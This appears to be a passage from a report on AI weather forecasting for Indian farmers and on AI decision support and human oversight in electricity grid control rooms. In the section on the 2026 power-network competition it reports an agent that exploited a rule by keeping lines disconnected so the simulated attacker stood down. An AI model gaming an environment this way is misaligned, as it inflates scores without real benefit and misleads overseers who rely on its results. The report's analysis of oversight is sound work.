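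The guarantee is an average over all cases. If the interval contains the temperature on 95% of ordinary days but on only 45% of very hot days, and one day in ten is very hot, the overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

For a hospital planning for heat, the interval would still be wrong on more than half of the hot days. The hospital could calculate a separate interval from past hot days, if there are enough of them.

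The guarantee also fails when new cases stop resembling the old ones, which can happen when the forecasting system changes. ECMWF found that errors grew by up to 20% when it started the old AIFS from the new analysis. If errors follow a normal distribution and all grow by 20%, a 90% interval contains the outcome only 83% of the time.

Acting on a forecast can make its error interval much less reliable. Suppose past forecasts of electricity demand were within 2 units of actual demand on 90% of days, and nobody responded to them. The forecaster now predicts 100 units and alerts customers, who switch off 5 units. Demand is about 95, outside the interval of 98 to 102. The interval will miss on most days with an alert because it is based on errors from days without one. A forecaster can rebuild it from days with alerts, but only after customers have acted on several bad intervals. Searching for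 the best action also breaks the 90% guarantee, because the search picks cases in which the model's errors make the action look unusually good.

### Testing for one decision: when to plant in India

An Indian farmer who plants after the first rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows, so farmers need to know when continuous rain will start in their own area. The India Meteorological Department predicts weeks ahead when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date reveals little about the rest of the country.

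Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested how well six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model predicted past onset dates of the rainy season. They defined onset as the first five-day wet spell typical of the local rainy season, with a calendar rule to exclude false starts, and took the true dates from rain gauges. They measured the average error in days, missed onsets, and false alarms, which can lead farmers to plant much too early. They compared the models with a forecast that gives the average historical date every year.

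In India's core monsoon zone between 2019 and 2024, most models predicted the monsoon's onset up to 15 days ahead with errors about two days smaller than those of the historical average. At 16 to 30 days, most were no better than the average or were worse. Each place has only one onset a year, so six seasons are very little evidence. The researchers therefore also ran the models on 1965 to 1978, before the AI models' training data begin, although starting conditions from before the satellite era may be less accurate.

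No model was best on every measure and in every region. The team chose AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, partly for practical reasons. The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* says these two "best predicted the monsoon". That is a stronger claim than the researchers made, since they concluded that the sample was too small to rank the models definitively.

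The historical average is also too easy to beat. By late June, a farmer who is still waiting for rain knows that an early onset is no longer possible. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, built a baseline that includes this knowledge:

P(onset next week, given none so far) = P(onset next week) / P(no onset so far)

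For one area at about 18° north, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. If they have not started by that date, the chance rises to 42%. NeuralGCM's raw probabilities were overconfident and scored worse than this baseline, so sending them to farmers could have left the farmers less well informed.

The team instead combined the two AI models with the baseline, using weights that depend on the forecast's lead time. Combining them also calibrated the probabilities. In tests on 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast's Brier score was about 15% better than the baseline's at one week ahead, with a smaller advantage out to four weeks. In tests on 1965 to 1978, the advantage lasted only three weeks.

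In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent the combined forecasts in weekly text messages to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The messages gave probabilities because a family that depends entirely on its crop can accept less risk of a false start than one with another income. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-Powered Weather Forecasting for 38 Million Indian Farmers* (2025) reports that the organisation led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers.

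That year was an unusually hard test because the monsoon reached Kerala very early and then stopped moving north for more than two weeks. On 20 May, AIFS and NeuralGCM had already forecast the early rain and then almost three dry weeks across much of central India. The combined forecast's Brier score for the season was about 20% better than that of the historical average. Any model looks better against the average date in an unusual year, but the combined forecast also beat the baseline that includes what farmers already know. Both evaluations appeared before the 2026 monsoon, so they cover only one season of real use.

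Whether the forecasts are useful to farmers is a separate question from whether they are accurate. The researchers chose monsoon onset partly because earlier experimental research had found that farmers who received onset forecasts changed their decisions about planting and about inputs such as seed. Aitken and colleagues argue that such changes are a better test than a single season's harvest. Suppose ordinary seed yields 10 units in a good season and nothing after a false start, while drought-tolerant seed yields 7.5 and 5. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of a false start, the expected yields are

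ordinary seed: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

drought-tolerant seed: 0.7 × 7.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.75

A farmer who can't survive a year without a crop may sensibly choose drought-tolerant seed. A researcher who compared harvests would find that following the forecast had reduced this farmer's yield by a quarter in seven seasons out of ten.

The argument assumes that farmers understand the forecast correctly and that its probabilities are calibrated. Farmers who believe an overconfident forecast will also change their decisions, and may be worse off. A trial that measures only changed decisions does not show whether the forecast is calibrated or overconfident, so the ministry also needs to keep comparing the probabilities it sends with the dates when the rains begin.

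## Human approval and legal duties in the grid control room

A grid operator may have only minutes to act on a warning about an overloaded line. Control rooms usually rely on a person to approve each change as a safeguard, but its value depends on whether that person has the time and information to recognise bad advice.

### From the alarm to the instruction

eGridGPT is a project of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies. It connects a language model to a digital twin of the grid. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, describe a workflow of 11 steps, which in shortened form is:

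1. The operator asks a question while live measurements from the grid stream in.
2. The language model drafts possible responses, which the operator doesn't see yet.
3. The digital twin simulates them and passes on only the most workable.
4. The operator assesses these and can add a complication, such as a failed communication link.
5. The twin runs again, and a second filter removes anything that could cause a major outage.
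6. The operator picks one of the remaining options or does nothing.

The system itself can't change anything on the grid. Choi and colleagues leave the last step to a person partly because the software is not legally accountable.

*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) shows what an operator might see when a control room receives 1,000 alarms an hour. An AI assistant condenses the alarms into a few messages with yes/no questions. The operator decides whether the assistant should restart the data link when measurements from several substations stop, rerun the power-flow calculation when lines overload, or change the generators' output when the grid's frequency falls.

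The question asking an operator to approve rerunning a calculation looks like the one asking to change the generators' output, but only changing the output can do harm. An operator who has just answered yes to several harmless questions could easily answer yes to the next one too. It would be safer to display questions about changing the output differently, along with the line flows that the digital twin predicts.

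The time available depends on the problem. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's large grids. Its *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires an assessment of the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. It also restricts how long a grid may exceed its most critical limits, and NERC's glossary caps that time at 30 minutes. Kroposki's target for eGridGPT is 1,000 simulated scenarios in half an hour. No operator could read that many results, so what the operator considers depends largely on the filters.

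The operator can refuse the software's advice for any reason. But once the operator issues it as an official instruction, the NERC standard requires the power stations and local network companies that receive it to comply, unless the action is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements. They can't refuse an instruction because it seems unwise, so the operator may be the last person who can stop a plan for that reason.

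The digital twin is also not a fully independent check on the language model. Choi and colleagues plan to train the model partly on data that the twin generates, and NREL expects digital twins both to verify AI answers and to supply training data. If the twin's records give a line too high a limit, the language model may learn to overload that line, and the twin will not flag the overload. ECMWF's AI and physics-based models can share errors for a similar reason.

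### What operators have used so far

The 2024 report on eGridGPT tested only one task, matching equipment names between two computer models of the same grid. The language model did in under a minute what takes staff several weeks. That is useful, but the test did not measure the quality of the model's advice in an emergency.

*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the project had an alarm dashboard running on a local AI model. Choi lists the remaining obstacles, including emergencies unlike anything in the training data and a shortage of training data, because utilities keep theirs confidential. Neither Choi's presentation nor Kroposki's reports a trial in which operators made decisions with the system. Kroposki nevertheless names fully automating the link between eGridGPT and the twin as the next step, and wants more control-room automation, especially in emergencies,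 when people have the least time to check it.

GridOptions, a tool from the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT, is one of the first AI decision-support tools in a working control room, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). It suggests several plans for relieving congested lines, and operators choose which to use and carry it out themselves. The plans change how lines connect at substations, which redirects power without paying any generator to change its output.

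*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple plans of this kind could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20%. The figure doesn't show whether operators choose better with the tool than without it, or how often they reject a bad plan.

### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

The French grid operator RTE has tested AI agents more thoroughly, though only on simulated grids. In its Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, an agent controls a grid in five-minute steps. It can switch lines, rearrange the connections inside substations and change generators' output. As on a real grid, a line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects. Before acting, the agent can simulate an action and check the resulting power flows.

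The grids grew from 20 lines in 2019 to 59 in 2020, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). One leading agent in 2019 had a simple rule to do nothing while every line was below 80% of its limit, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019).

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition with more than 300 participants. Agents had to keep the grid running through 24 separate weeks. Doing nothing scored 0, completing a week scored 80, and reducing costs by a further 20% scored 100. The winning team, from Baidu, averaged 59 in the contest where an opponent kept disconnecting lines and 51 in the contest where the mix of power sources was unfamiliar. The organisers' own rule-based system scored about 25. The top ten teams in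 both contests all simulated actions before taking them.

A later edition also tested whether agents called for help at the right times. Each agent could send alarms to an imaginary human operator, but each alarm drew on a limited "attention budget". According to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), the best agent used a neural network to predict how actions would affect the lines, searched up to four steps ahead, and then simulated the most promising sequences. It raised an alarm only if none of them relieved the overload. The runner-up could use up its budget quickly.

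*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that relies on optimisation and simulation. In the 2026 edition, the agent completed 189 of 208 test weeks on a grid with 186 lines, which means it failed 19 times in the equivalent of four years. The scenarios were deliberately harsh. The agent completed 706 of 764 practice weeks, compared with only 152 when no action was taken. The team found no detectable benefit from adding learned components.

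The agent's practice runs show how much the simulated check can matter. One of its components is an existing optimiser that uses the DC approximation. Running alone, the optimiser completed only 70 weeks, fewer than doing nothing. But the agent simulates the optimiser's proposals before using them, and in that role the optimiser was the most valuable component tested. Without it, the agent completed 631 weeks instead of 706.

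The competition's check is easier to pass than a real one would be, for several reasons:

- The agent's simulations leave out unannounced outages.
- The main check looks only ten minutes ahead, with a longer check of 40 minutes in some emergencies.
- The check and the "real" grid in the competition use the same kind of power-flow calculation on the same grid data. A real control room's data may be wrong.

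Krame Kadurha and colleagues had a small version of the data problem. On the competition's server, the figures their agent used to estimate the effect of switching still reflected the grid's original layout after lines had opened. The simulation, however, used the correct layout and could catch the resulting bad proposals.

The agent also took advantage of a competition rule under which the simulated opponent cancels an attack in a region if one of the lines it could attack there is already out of service. The team had the agent keep one such line disconnected in each region. With this trick, the agent faced 62 attacks instead of 2,378 over the 764 practice weeks, and completed 27 more of those weeks. On a real grid, disconnecting the lines would not prevent lightning strikes and would only remove spare capacity. The trick is model exploitation, although the team used it knowingly and reported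 it.

### How well people catch bad advice

Researchers usually study reliance on automated advice by making some of it wrong on purpose, so that they can count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. For example, *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) used a simulated AI that suggested the best option in five of eight trials, a weaker one in two and the worst in one. Participants did not know how accurate the AI was.

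The evidence below comes from other occupations. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all groups classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists got 20% right, the moderately experienced got 25%, and even the most experienced got only 45%.

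People can also trust good advice too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. On average, the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate.

Explanations and stated confidence seem to help less than designers hope. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on the AI, for instance by having them decide first. In an experiment with 199 people, these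 designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. They would also take time in a control room.

Grid operators train for emergencies and can rerun a simulation, so they may do better than these participants. But they also have less time than a radiologist and face far more alarms.

Human approval can do harm as well as good because operators sometimes reject correct recommendations. If 950 of 1,000 recommendations are right, and operators reject half of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, they stop 25 bad actions and 95 good ones. Their approval is then worth having only if a bad action does more than 3.8 times (95/25) as much harm as the loss of a good one. That is likely if the bad action could black out a city, but not if it slightly raises fuel costs.

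### Legal duties in Europe and North America

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. In the text adopted in 2024, these include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. The Act's preamble describes such components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety but are not needed for the infrastructure to function.

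Whether a learned simulator counts as a safety component therefore depends more on its purpose than on its design. A network that detects dangerous overloads and disconnects equipment probably would count, while one that forecasts tomorrow's demand so that an operator can schedule cheap power stations probably wouldn't. A tool like GridOptions is harder to classify, because relieving congestion both saves money and prevents overloads.

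Some learned simulators may not be "AI systems" under the Act. The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on that definition exclude some machine-learning models that only speed up established simulation or optimisation methods. That description fits a network that gives a conventional power-flow solver its starting point fairly well, but not one that recommends actions to an operator. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) goes too far when it infers a duty of human oversight simply from the grid's status as critical infrastructure.

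The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. The company using the system must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, so it doesn't require a person to approve every action. It also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a control room could formally comply even if its operators noticed wrong advice as rarely as the radiologists did.

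These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The United States has no comparable law for the grid. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) says that there is no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and that standards won't keep pace with its adoption. The requirements in NERC's operations standard don't mention AI. If a transmission company exceeds a limit after following bad advice, it must bring the grid back within that limit, just as it would if its own staff had made the mistake, and must keep records of what it did.

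Texas RE, the regional body that works with NERC in Texas, gives more specific guidance in a presentation, *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026). It rates AI as a moderate risk, advises human review of AI recommendations, and tells companies to fit AI into NERC's existing rules. This advice creates no new duty.

### Approval, automatic limits and staged action

A control room can let a person approve each action, let software act within fixed limits while a person is on call, or carry out an action in small, reversible steps. Each arrangement catches different errors.

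| Arrangement | Time it needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Minutes | Plans that conflict with something the operator knows, such as a repair crew on a line | Plausible bad advice, and dangers the software never mentions |
| Automatic limits, person on call | Seconds or less for the limits, minutes for the person | Settings or flows outside the fixed range | Bad combinations of settings that are each within range |
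| Staged or reversible action | Minutes for each stage | Wrong predictions of an action's effect | Weaknesses that appear only after the next outage |

In the 2026 competition, a line above its limit disconnects after a little over 15 minutes, which gives an operator time to consider a plan. A line above twice its limit disconnects at once, so human approval would come too late. The software adds little delay, since Krame Kadurha and colleagues' agent made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an assistant that also makes recommendations in under a second, checks whether the grid would survive a further failure, and leaves the rest of the time to the operator.

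Human approval also doesn't help with risks that the model fails to flag. Dziho demonstrates a simple model that flags parts of a network at risk of abnormal voltage. It was right in 84% of cases, but it missed 5 of the 21 parts that were at risk. An operator who judged every flag correctly would still miss those five.

Automatic limits are the only one of these safeguards fast enough for a sudden severe overload. They can be as simple as a cap on how far the software may change a generator's output, or the competition's rule that an agent may rearrange only one substation per region at a time. A person on call is slower, because someone who hasn't been following events needs time to understand them. Stewart and colleagues warn that AI could leave people without an understanding of the system it depends on. That would make the person on call less useful if the automatic limits failed.

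Acting in stages can catch errors that the AI and the digital twin share, because the operator checks the prediction against a meter. Suppose a line with a 100 MW limit is carrying 108 MW. The software proposes moving 40 MW of generation from north to south, and the twin predicts that this will lower the flow by 20 MW, to 88 MW. The operator first moves 10 MW, which should lower the flow by 5 MW, but the meter shows a drop of only 1 MW. At that rate the full plan would leave the line overloaded at 104 MW, so the operator stops and looks for another plan. The first step has to be large enough for its effect to be distinguishable from ordinary changes in demand, and the operator needs time for a second attempt.

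Some actions, such as opening or closing a line, can't be done in stages and may not be quickly reversible. In the 2026 competition, an agent that has switched a line must wait 15 minutes before switching it again, and by then an overloaded neighbouring line may be about to disconnect. Reversing a change in generation requires spare capacity. In Krame Kadurha and colleagues' practice runs, the generators could reduce their output by a median of 151 MW at the end of completed weeks, but by only 79 MW at the end of runs that failed because no workable generator settings remained. A rule meant to preserve this margin had no clear effect on how many weeks the agent completed.

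Stewart and colleagues suggest matching the safeguard to the consequences, with manual control and a fallback for dangerous actions and more automation for harmless ones. For a moderately overloaded line, an operator could approve a plan, carry out a small part of it and check the meter before continuing. The automatic limits would stay on throughout in case the overload worsened before the operator finished.
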